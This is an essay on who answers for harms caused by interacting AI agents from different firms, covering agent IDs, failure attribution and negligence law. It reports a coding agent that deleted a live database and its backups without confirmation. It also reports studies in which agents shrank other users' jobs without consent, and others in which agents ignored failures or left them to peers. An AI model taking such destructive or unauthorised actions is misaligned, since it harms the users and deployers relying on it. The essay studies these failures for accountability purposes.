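# The accountability gap when harms arise from AI agents of different developers

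## How responsibility gets lost among several firms' agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little human involvement. People use agents to write software, keep calendars and place orders, and these agents increasingly interact with agents that work for other people or firms. When an agent causes harm, the parties who may have to answer for it are the developer, which built the agent or the model inside it, and the deployer, the firm or person that put it to use. Accountability means being identifiable as the one who must explain a harm and bear its consequences. Liability is narrower and means a legal duty to compensate. An accountability gap exists when someone has clearly been harmed but nobody can establish who must answer for it.

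In a hypothetical case, a resident tells her household assistant, an agent from firm A, to cut heating costs in midwinter. Her energy supplier's agent, from firm B, asks homes to shift their electricity use to other hours. The heat pump maker's agent, from firm C, interprets the combined messages to mean that nobody is home and lowers the heat. The pipes freeze and burst, causing €90,000 of damage to the flat. Each firm both developed and deployed its agent, and each agent did what its firm specified. The damage is an emergent harm, meaning that it resulted from the agents' interaction and not from a fault in any one of them.

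The resident now has to work out which agents were involved, which of them caused the harm, and what share each firm should pay. She can see the heat pump and the burst pipe, but the agents' messages are in three companies' logs, and she may not even know that the supplier's agent communicates with her heat pump. To establish cause, lawyers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given act, and here it depended on the acts of all three agents. Without either message, the heat pump agent would have had no reason to infer that the flat was empty, and without that inference the heat would have stayed on. Equal shares would be €30,000 each. A court that looked only at the last act would make firm C pay the full amount, and C would reply that the other two agents misled its own. Complete logs would show who was involved and much of what caused what, but not how to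 divide the bill.

### Too many contributors, or nobody in control

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a government's decisions when many officials contribute to them in many ways. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all played a part, so several people had contributed to the overdoses. Nissenbaum also listed the habit of blaming the computer as a separate obstacle to accountability.

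Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that responsibility can also be lost when an autonomous machine acts in ways its manufacturer could not foresee (summarised in Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Manufacturers ordinarily answer for defects in their products, but without control over the machine's actions, there is no proper target for blame. Society must then either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for what they do. Krook extends the argument to AI agents because both developer and user fail to predict what the agent will do, and the agent itself has no legal personhood.

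The problem of many hands is worth distinguishing from the responsibility gap, although Krook treats it as another way of describing that gap. Many hands can be a problem even in a government cabinet that uses no computers and whose members each fully control their part. A responsibility gap can arise when a single inventor builds one robot that learns to act in ways nobody controls. The two problems also need different remedies. Better records help when the trouble is the number of contributors, because someone can then work out who did what. If nobody had control, even perfect records can only confirm that, and the remaining option is a rule such as strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault.

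The heating example has some of both. Each firm controlled its own agent, but none controlled the combination. Matthias's argument is also weaker here than it first looks. Firm C could hardly have foreseen this pair of messages, but it could have foreseen that its agent would sometimes mistake an occupied flat for an empty one in January, and it could have set a minimum temperature. Anyone who thinks a careful heat pump maker would have done so will say that Firm C was at fault and that the harm was not purely emergent. The size of the gap depends partly on how much care the law expects of firms whose products interact with unfamiliar products from other firms.

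### Who answers for a single agent

In the "Accountability Diffusion" passage of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that accountability can become diffuse when several AI systems take part in a decision, much as it does in groups of people. They argue that the problem is worse when the outcome is emergent and difficult or even impossible to attribute to one agent. They call for mechanisms that divide credit, blame and responsibility among AI systems acting jointly. Such a mechanism would help with causation but would not settle who pays, since an agent has no money and somebody would still have to connect each agent to a firm.

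Hammond and colleagues identify two legal challenges. The first is that it is often unclear who, if anyone, is liable for harm done by a single agent. Liability commonly depends on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care where care was owed, so perhaps neither the developer nor the user is liable if neither intended the harm or should have expected it. Courts have so far said little about what developers and users should expect of agents. The second challenge is dividing responsibility among several agents once it is clear who is liable for each. Hammond and colleagues think existing doctrine could help with this, and mention joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. That rule doesn't help the resident, however, if none of the three firms is liable.

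Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to test their agents together, but that commercial sensitivity could stop them. Under negligence law, a firm that has never run its agent alongside a competitor's can benefit, because it can say more credibly that it did not expect the harm. A court might find that a reasonable firm would have tested the agents together, but there is too little case law to count on that.

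The loss of a database in April 2026 shows how much can go wrong even when only one agent is involved. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) relays the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion required no human confirmation, and in about nine seconds it erased the live database and the backups on the same volume.

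Everyone knew within a day which agent had done it, but responsibility was less clear. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, lists Cursor, Anysphere (the firm behind Cursor) and Anthropic as alleged developers, PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as the injured parties. Crane blamed both the agent and Railway's interface, which carried out a destructive command without a check. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described a "rogue customer AI" to which someone had granted a token with full permissions, and which then called an old endpoint that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. These accounts can all be true. Anthropic's model, Cursor's safeguards, PocketOS's token and Railway's endpoint each seem to be a necessary part of the explanation.

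The agent also produced a confession, which included the sentence "I didn't verify." This is of little use for accountability, because a language model's explanation of its earlier actions is not a log of them, and the agent cannot compensate anyone. Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of contact between its chief executive and Crane, and also patched the endpoint. This made the question of who should pay much less urgent, though Crane still counted 30 hours of disruption for his business.

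### When everyone could act

When many people are involved, responsibility is hard to assign after a harm, and people may also act differently beforehand. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a problem because others could act. The classic evidence is an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One of the voices, which was a recording, then began to sound like someone having a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. The intercom carried one voice at a time, so no student could find out what the others were doing.

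*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in AI agents. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager agent split the job into eight modules, and eight coder agents built one each. The researchers chose two goals that conflict. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, where treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal means treating at least 27, which alone raises the average cost to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how many sick patients to miss for the sake of the budget. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender with a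 limit on misinformation that conflicted with a target for views.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or, for the recommender, the share of the top 50 articles free of misinformation. Teams scored lower than single agents on both tasks, by very different amounts:

| Model (all by Anthropic) | Sepsis: points lost by the team | Recommender: points lost by the team |
|---|---|---|
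| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who tests an agent on its own therefore learns little about how a team of the same agents will behave, and presumably even less about a team that includes another developer's agents.

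To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points above teams on average. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. On the recommender task, it fell only from 12 points to 10. Diffusion of responsibility therefore accounts for much more of the gap on the sepsis task than on the recommender. Even the sepsis result shows only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but did not assign the behaviours.

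The parallel with Darley and Latané's students is also looser than the shared name suggests, because the students heard the seizure, while many of the coder agents never saw the program fail. Each agent worked on its own module, and nobody ran the whole program. When agents did see a failure, they often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Like the heat pump agent, they were staying within their assigned tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to do this, and that agents that overstep can cause harm of their own.

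Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close it either, roughly as one would expect from the 1968 experiment. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder named as safety lead. The lead alone was next best. The specification alone helped modestly and did not make agents test more, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious. In another test, on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single-agent level.

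It is unclear how this remedy would work across companies. The safety lead had permission to change any file in the project, whoever had written it, but firm A's assistant has no permission to change firm C's rule for recognising an empty flat. Nor did a project manager divide the work among the three firms.

### Agents with different users

All the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* shared one goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person and draw on the same limited resource, which is closer to the heating example. It compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody, across 77 scenarios in four simulated settings.

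In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Larger teams were more passive. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues consider this consistent with no agent taking responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a lead agent improved the result at every team size.

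Responsibility can get lost at a handoff, when one agent passes instructions, data or a task to another. This happened in a setting where personal assistants arranged a shared food order or booking and one user made a specific request, in some scenarios for a medical reason. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request was sent to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the message in front of it at the decisive moment in only 47–67%. The sender could show that it had sent the message, and the recipient could show that it had acted on everything it had read. Having a lead did not help in this setting, but a technical block on checkout until the agent had read its pending messages did. With the block, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request on a second try, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

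Separate agents can do better than a coordinator. In a third setting, a fully booked clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of teams using Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. But someone had to be able to give every agent the same instructions, and the researchers concede that shared workspaces may not have a lead or added guidance.

### What nobody has mixed yet

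Neither study shows how agents of different developers behave together. Every team in *Aligning AI Teams* ran on a single Anthropic model. Paliskara and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, but they report their main results for each model separately, not for mixed teams. One of their findings suggests that mixing would matter. In the computing-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. If the two kinds worked together, the losses might fall mainly on the users of the more restrained agents. But mixing models might also help, since copies of one model can share the same blind spots.

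A further limit, which matters more for accountability, is that the experimenters had every agent's transcript. They could see who sent what, when the other agent read it and what it did next, information that the owner of a flooded flat does not have.

A small experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes closest to the "everyone followed the specification" pattern. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have drivers yield to the right, and another on Indian rules, which have them yield to the left. They then simulated an ambulance approaching from behind two cars driven by these models. The cars blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training, even though each model applied the rules it had learned. GPT-3.5 is old and the set-up was crude, but the failure does not depend on a lack of intelligence, since two competent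 drivers with incompatible conventions would have the same problem.

None of the real incidents in these works is a clear case of AI agents from different developers causing harm together. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the multi-agent risks in their survey had not yet emerged. By 2026 Paliskara and colleagues could point to serious harm from groups of agents in an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face and the hijacking of a public German wiki, but the sources they cite connect both to OpenAI. The PocketOS incident involved several firms but only one agent, while the wiki incident involved many agents from one developer. The heating example, which combines several firms with many agents, is hypothetical.

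## Agent IDs and the tracing of harms

To find out what happened in her flat, the resident would need a record of what each agent sent to the others. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, worked with varying co-authors over three papers to develop a proposal for how such records could be created.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three measures. Agent identifiers show other parties that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. Activity logs record some of the agent's inputs and outputs so investigators can later reconstruct what it did.

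Monitoring is the measure that might have saved the pipes. Chan and colleagues think it suits clear rules best, because the software has to decide immediately. A ban on letting any flat drop below 8°C in freezing weather is such a rule, and Firm C could have enforced it without knowing anything about the other firms. Firms A and B could have watched their own agents all winter without noticing a problem, since requests to save money or shift load look harmless. Chan and colleagues note that some behaviour is a problem only in combination, such as when agents together push up prices, and suggest using identifiers to track which agents have dealt with one another.

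An identifier can come with an "agent card", which might describe the underlying system, the particular agent's goals and permissions, and the people and firms behind it. Logs can be anything from a brief summary to a complete record, but more detailed logs cost more and intrude more on privacy. How long firms keep them also matters. Some cloud providers offer business customers AI models without logging, and Google's version in 2024 kept logs for only 72 hours. If the resident took a week to learn that firm B was involved, the logs might already be gone.

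### What an ID contains

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) work out the identifier in more detail. They assign IDs to instances, each roughly one user's running session with an AI system. They compare an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747. Two instances of the same system can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. The resident can read the name of firm C's product on her heat pump, but she needs to trace the instance that controlled her heating that night.

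An ID has two parts, an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which in the simplest version is a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any useful information about the instance, either included in the ID or linked from it. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including a system card (a document about the system's properties and test results), a database of known incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

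The deployer issues the ID and attaches it to what the agent sends. The user receives the ID directly, as do the services and other agents that the agent deals with. Auditors and regulators can get it later, from those parties or from records. Some of the information in an ID can be restricted to certain parties. For example, an ID might include the user's identity but reveal it only to government authorities.

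An ID is useless if anyone can fake it. Encrypted connections protect against attackers who alter an ID on its way to the recipient. Digital signatures protect against IDs invented in a deployer's name, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output protects against genuine IDs being attached to a different agent. These techniques establish who wrote the ID, but the information in it may still be wrong, for instance because the deployer forgot to update the system card.

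Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user's agent makes scam phone calls through sub-agents, which may run at several deployers. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, perhaps with a warrant for the logs, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might identify the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would mainly save time.

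The heating case is harder in one respect, because the three agents have no common ancestor. They are connected only by the messages they exchanged, so each agent would have to store the IDs of the agents that sent it messages.

### From the agent to a firm

An ID helps the resident only if it leads to someone who can pay. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore add identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when someone has good reason to ask, as internet providers do when they give customer information to criminal investigators. Binding does not determine who is to blame, but Chan and colleagues think it could be useful even when the person or company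 is only partly responsible.

The 2025 paper also proposes incident reporting by agents as well as humans. A deployer can monitor its own agent and still miss the harm that agent does elsewhere. If agent A passes malicious code to agent B, A's deployer would not see the effect on B, but B could report it. In the heating case, firm C's agent might have reported the two messages it received if it had noticed that they were hard to reconcile.

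Finally, Chan and colleagues want ways to undo an agent's actions, which they call rollbacks. Banks already do this when they reverse fraudulent payments. A rollback could have restored the resident's heating at two in the morning, but it cannot repair a burst pipe. For physical harm, Chan and colleagues suggest prevention or some other remedy, such as compensation, which again raises the question of who pays.

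### The burst pipe with full records

Suppose all three firms had adopted the whole proposal. The heat pump agent's log shows a request from the household assistant at 21:05 to keep heating to a minimum, and one from the energy supplier's agent at 22:30 to use no power before 06:00. At 22:31 the heat pump agent concludes that the flat is empty and lowers the target temperature to 4°C. Each request carries an ID that can be traced to a firm.

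The resident would now know which firms were involved, the order of events and the exact contents of the messages. Nobody could plausibly deny having sent one. If firm B's agent sent the same request to thousands of other homes and their pipes survived, its logs would help firm B argue that the request was harmless in itself. If firm C logs its agent's reasoning as well as its actions, those logs would also contain the mistaken inference.

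The log would not settle whether firm A's assistant should have mentioned that someone was at home, how much care firm C owed, or how to divide the cost.

### Theft, privacy, opting out and rival firms

Attackers could steal IDs and use them to act in someone else's name. Chan and colleagues worry that people who rely too heavily on IDs will accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to defend themselves. They argue that everyone with access to an ID should be able to see when it has been compromised, and that investigators should not treat IDs as conclusive evidence. This seems right, but it means a firm can always dispute an ID, and someone will have to check whether the ID is reliable.

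Privacy is a harder problem, because a record of what agents do is also a record of what their users do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identification means for the people on whose behalf agents act. A heat pump's log, for example, would be useful to a burglar because it shows when the agent has inferred that nobody is home. Chan and colleagues propose collecting only as much data as the risk of an activity justifies, and releasing data that identifies individuals only to someone who shows a compelling need or after an independent adjudicator approves. The household assistant's ordinary shopping would then require less detailed records than its control of the heating, but somebody has to decide in advance which activities are risky, and few people would have considered a request to save money risky.

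Some deployers will not issue IDs, and some users will run agents on their own computers. Chan and colleagues suggest that the services agents need could restrict those without IDs. A bank could refuse large transactions from them, or a website could limit how many requests they make. Firm C could likewise ignore instructions from unidentified agents. Regulators or courts could also consider the use of such measures when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. The papers acknowledge that if important services accept only agents from certified deployers, users may have to rely on a few large companies. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services.

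The replies are least developed on logs that rival firms hold separately. Chan and colleagues point out that combining logs could show how a malfunction spreads from one agent to another, and they mention data trusts, in which accountable representatives decide who may use the data. In the scam case, the police can get a warrant, but a resident with a flooded flat cannot, and each firm has a reason to withhold any log that might show it is liable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open who should be able to obtain identity information to seek redress. Unless the law requires firms to keep and share logs, as some have proposed, the resident may have to start a lawsuit before she knows which firm to sue.

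### Finding the decisive error

Even complete records have to be interpreted, and agents' logs can be very long. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the task of identifying, from the transcript of a failed run, which agent was responsible and at which step it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

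The task in the benchmark is to find the "decisive error" in a failed run. An agent's mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while keeping everything before it and letting the later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts as the answer. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best result for the exact step was 14.2%.

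Scores have risen a lot since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how errors spread through a run, and then have a model judge which repair would have rescued it. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine handoffs and check whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, misread it or adopted it without verification. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models for the answer, as one of their comparisons. The best results from these three papers, including one for an earlier method called CHIEF, are:

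| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5; Zheng and colleagues) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8; Zheng and colleagues) |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 68.8% (CHIEF; listed by Liao and colleagues) | 54.0% (BLADE; Guo and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, errors planted in one system | 84.0% (BLADE; Guo and colleagues) | 80.9% (BLADE; Guo and colleagues) |

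The percentages in the top row need some caution because they are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which each run is worth 3.6 points. Those in the bottom row are probably higher because researchers planted the errors, so each run had a known mistake to find.

These results are already useful for debugging. Guo and colleagues estimate that analysing all 1,228 of their failed runs cost about $1.90, and a developer who gets a wrong answer can try something else. In a dispute over €90,000, a method that identifies the wrong agent about one time in five might be a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for a judgment.

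### Whose transcript, and which error

Like the experiments on agent teams, these tests provide a single transcript of the whole run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from its logs, because the logs show what the agents produced but not what they received. On a new set of 220 failures, one of the paper's methods found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with full records, and 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and background information about the system. Its accuracy in finding the agent that caused the failure fell less, from 66% to 54%.

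Firm C has the inputs and outputs of its own agent but only the messages that firms A and B sent, so it cannot see the resident's original instruction or how firm A's assistant interpreted it. Chen and colleagues could also test their guesses by rerunning the failed system from a suspect step, which raised their accuracy at identifying the faulty step to 33%. Doing this for the burst pipe would require all three firms to run their agents together again, and a lawsuit would give each of them a reason to refuse.

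The other problem is the assumption that each failure has one decisive error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failures from simulated customer-service tasks and could verify a decisive step in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent had just stopped before the job was done. Those failures did not even involve agents from several firms. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three human experts independently annotate 289 runs. The experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task.

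*DCFA* (2026) relaxes the assumption. It covers failures in which several errors combine and no single correction would make the run succeed, and it picks the correction that would help most. In the burst pipe case, by contrast, changing any one of the three agents' actions would have prevented the damage.

Each agent did what its firm specified, so it is not clear that any of those actions was a mistake. If none was, the Who&When definition does not identify a responsible agent. If all three were, the earliest counts, and the blame falls on firm A's assistant for passing on the resident's wish to save money. Chen and colleagues instead define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which would probably be when firm C's agent lowered the heat. Applying two reasonable labelling rules to the same complete log can therefore put the blame on different firms.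 BLADE's check of each handoff might flag firm C's misreading, but it judges agents against the requirements of a shared task, and these three agents had no shared task.

### Standards in late 2026

Many groups are developing technical standards. NIST, the US government's standards agency, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its staff have published blog posts on agent identity. Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) followed in October with design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These posts are not binding. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, is developing an open framework called KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"). According to its *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the framework should work across the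 full range of protocols that agents use.

Google's 2025 Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different organisations exchange messages over the web. It has its own kind of agent card, a file in which an agent's provider describes what the agent can do and how others should authenticate themselves to it. The card describes a service rather than a single running instance, so it would help the resident identify firm B but not find the conversation with her heat pump. Web developers can already link logs using Trace Context, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted in 2020. It adds a shared tracking number to each request so that engineers can match entries in different services' logs. The three firms could use something similar, but it would help only if they also showed one another their logs.

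Although many organisations are involved, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than one might expect between the W3C and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols. However, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in August that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government did not yet have a unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents. Competing companies are unlikely to find it easy to adopt a shared system if a single government has not managed to do so internally.

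The IETF is doing the work closest to the heating case. Flanagan describes a session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents at its recent meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which IETF participants usually use to discuss whether a problem deserves a working group.

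## Quoine v B2C2 and what existing law can do

While engineers work on standards, courts have to settle disputes under existing law. One useful precedent is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a cryptocurrency case in which two companies' trading programs produced a result that neither company had planned. Because these were conventional programs that followed fixed rules, not AI agents, the judges' task was easier than it would be in the heating case.

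### A password change and thirteen trades

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program set its prices based on those on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the failure was switched off.

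Over the next six days the exchange ran out of such orders. On the night of 19 April its software calculated, from the few that were left, that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best prices on offer, which by then came from B2C2, an English trading firm. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the firm's program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when it found too few orders to work from, because the program would have stopped running without a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether the buyers had that much, and one of them, a firm called Pulsar, held only about 13.5 bitcoin.

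Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract and breach of trust. The contract claim relied on the exchange's terms, under which filled orders were "irreversible". The two buyers were not parties to the case. The Court of Appeal rejected the trust claim but upheld the contract claim by four judges to one. The amount of damages was still to be settled.

### Whose state of mind counts

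Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract can fail on this ground if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knew it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party merely should have known, but only if that party behaved unconscionably. The defence was hard to apply because nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were complete.

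The majority held that the relevant knowledge was Boonen's. B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so whatever it did that night followed from choices he had made earlier. The judges therefore asked whether Boonen, when he chose the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit this. They also counted anything he learned before the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault and lets the program run to profit from it cannot claim not to have known.

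The evidence favoured Boonen. He had twice lowered the fallback price, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and that he had not known about Quoine's technical problems. The majority added that the buyers had not been mistaken about the terms of the trades. The programs on both sides had placed exactly the orders they were designed to place, and the buyers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly.

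Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that under this test Boonen would have had to know in advance that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would clearly have thought something had gone wrong, since Boonen himself emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm a third party. The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let programs make binding contracts and had not reserved a right to review them.

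Mance's approach arguably gives the more sensible result on these facts, though it leaves traders less sure which deals will stand. The majority's approach gives firms a reason not to study carefully how their programs could go wrong, because doing so may create evidence against them. Boonen succeeded partly because he had not thought in any detail about how someone might come to pay his fallback price. However, the words "should have known" limit how far such ignorance can help.

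### What the judges had to work with

The judges disagreed about the law but almost entirely agreed on the facts. Every user had accepted Quoine's terms, and every trade was a contract with a price and two parties. Users traded anonymously but could be identified afterwards by an identification number. Because B2C2's program was deterministic, an expert could explain step by step how it arrived at its prices. Boonen could also tell the court why he had chosen 10.

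The resident of the flooded flat has much less to rely on. She probably has a contract with each firm, but the firms may have no contracts with one another, and normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The records are spread across three companies' logs. AI agents are also generally not deterministic, so the same messages might not produce the same inference twice.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community to study such problems, and summarised their discussions in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The group left open whether the majority's reasoning in *Quoine* extends to AI agents. An agent may do something its programmer never contemplated, and the firm could then try to avoid liability on that basis. The group also saw a drawback in Mance's test, because the outcome would depend on what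 a court considered commercially reasonable.

B2C2 had an obvious defendant, too, because Quoine ran the exchange where all the traders met. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the operators of platforms for AI agents could owe a duty of care similar to that of developers, since allowing agents to interact without restrictions is a decision about safety. If the three heating agents had communicated through a smart-home platform, the resident could consider suing its operator, but if they contacted one another directly, there would be no platform operator to sue.

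Even Mance's test would not help her much. Anyone who saw the heating set to 4°C in an occupied flat in January would recognise a mistake, but she has no trade to cancel. She needs compensation, and the most likely route is negligence.

### The burst pipe as a negligence claim

The resident would have to show separately for each firm that it owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused damage of a foreseeable kind.

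Duty is probably the easiest part to establish. The IMDA group discussed a hypothetical personal assistant that exposes strangers' data when it hacks into a cloud provider to retrieve its user's details. Foreseeable harm was not enough to establish a duty there, because the firm behind the assistant had no close relationship with those strangers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. The resident, by contrast, is a customer of all three firms, and each firm knows that its agent can affect her home.

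Proving a lack of reasonable care is harder. Firm C could have set a minimum temperature, firm A could have made its assistant mention that someone was at home, and firm B could have told other agents to disregard its request in freezing weather. These precautions look easy in hindsight, but a court has to judge what was reasonable before the pipes burst. Some members of the IMDA group thought that firms closer to the final use should take more specific precautions, which would put most of the burden on firm C. Others thought that developers of the underlying models had the most control. The firms might also rely on terms of use that warn of unexpected behaviour, though Singapore and some other jurisdictions limit such disclaimers, or argue that the resident should have monitored her heating. For a product sold to the general public, the group suggested judging users by what a "reasonable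 non-technical user" would do.

Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not how it came about. In the IMDA group's example, a firm that deploys a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee financial loss. Firm C could likewise foresee frozen pipes, even if it could not foresee this pair of messages. Firm B has a stronger argument that property damage was not a foreseeable result of asking homes to use electricity at other times, but a request to use no power overnight in freezing weather weakens that argument. Some members of the group went further and argued that firms already know agents are unpredictable and accept that risk when they release them. If courts took this literally, almost any harm would count as foreseeable,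 so they would still need to limit which types of harm count.

### When two agents would have been enough

In the heating case all three agents were necessary, so each firm meets the "but for" test that lawyers usually apply to causation.

A small change to the facts reverses this result. Suppose that a simple thermostat lowers the heat whenever at least two of the three agents recommend it, and that all three do. Firm A can now correctly argue that the pipes would have burst even without its agent's recommendation, because the other two were enough. Firms B and C can argue the same, so no firm meets the test, although the three agents plainly caused the damage together.

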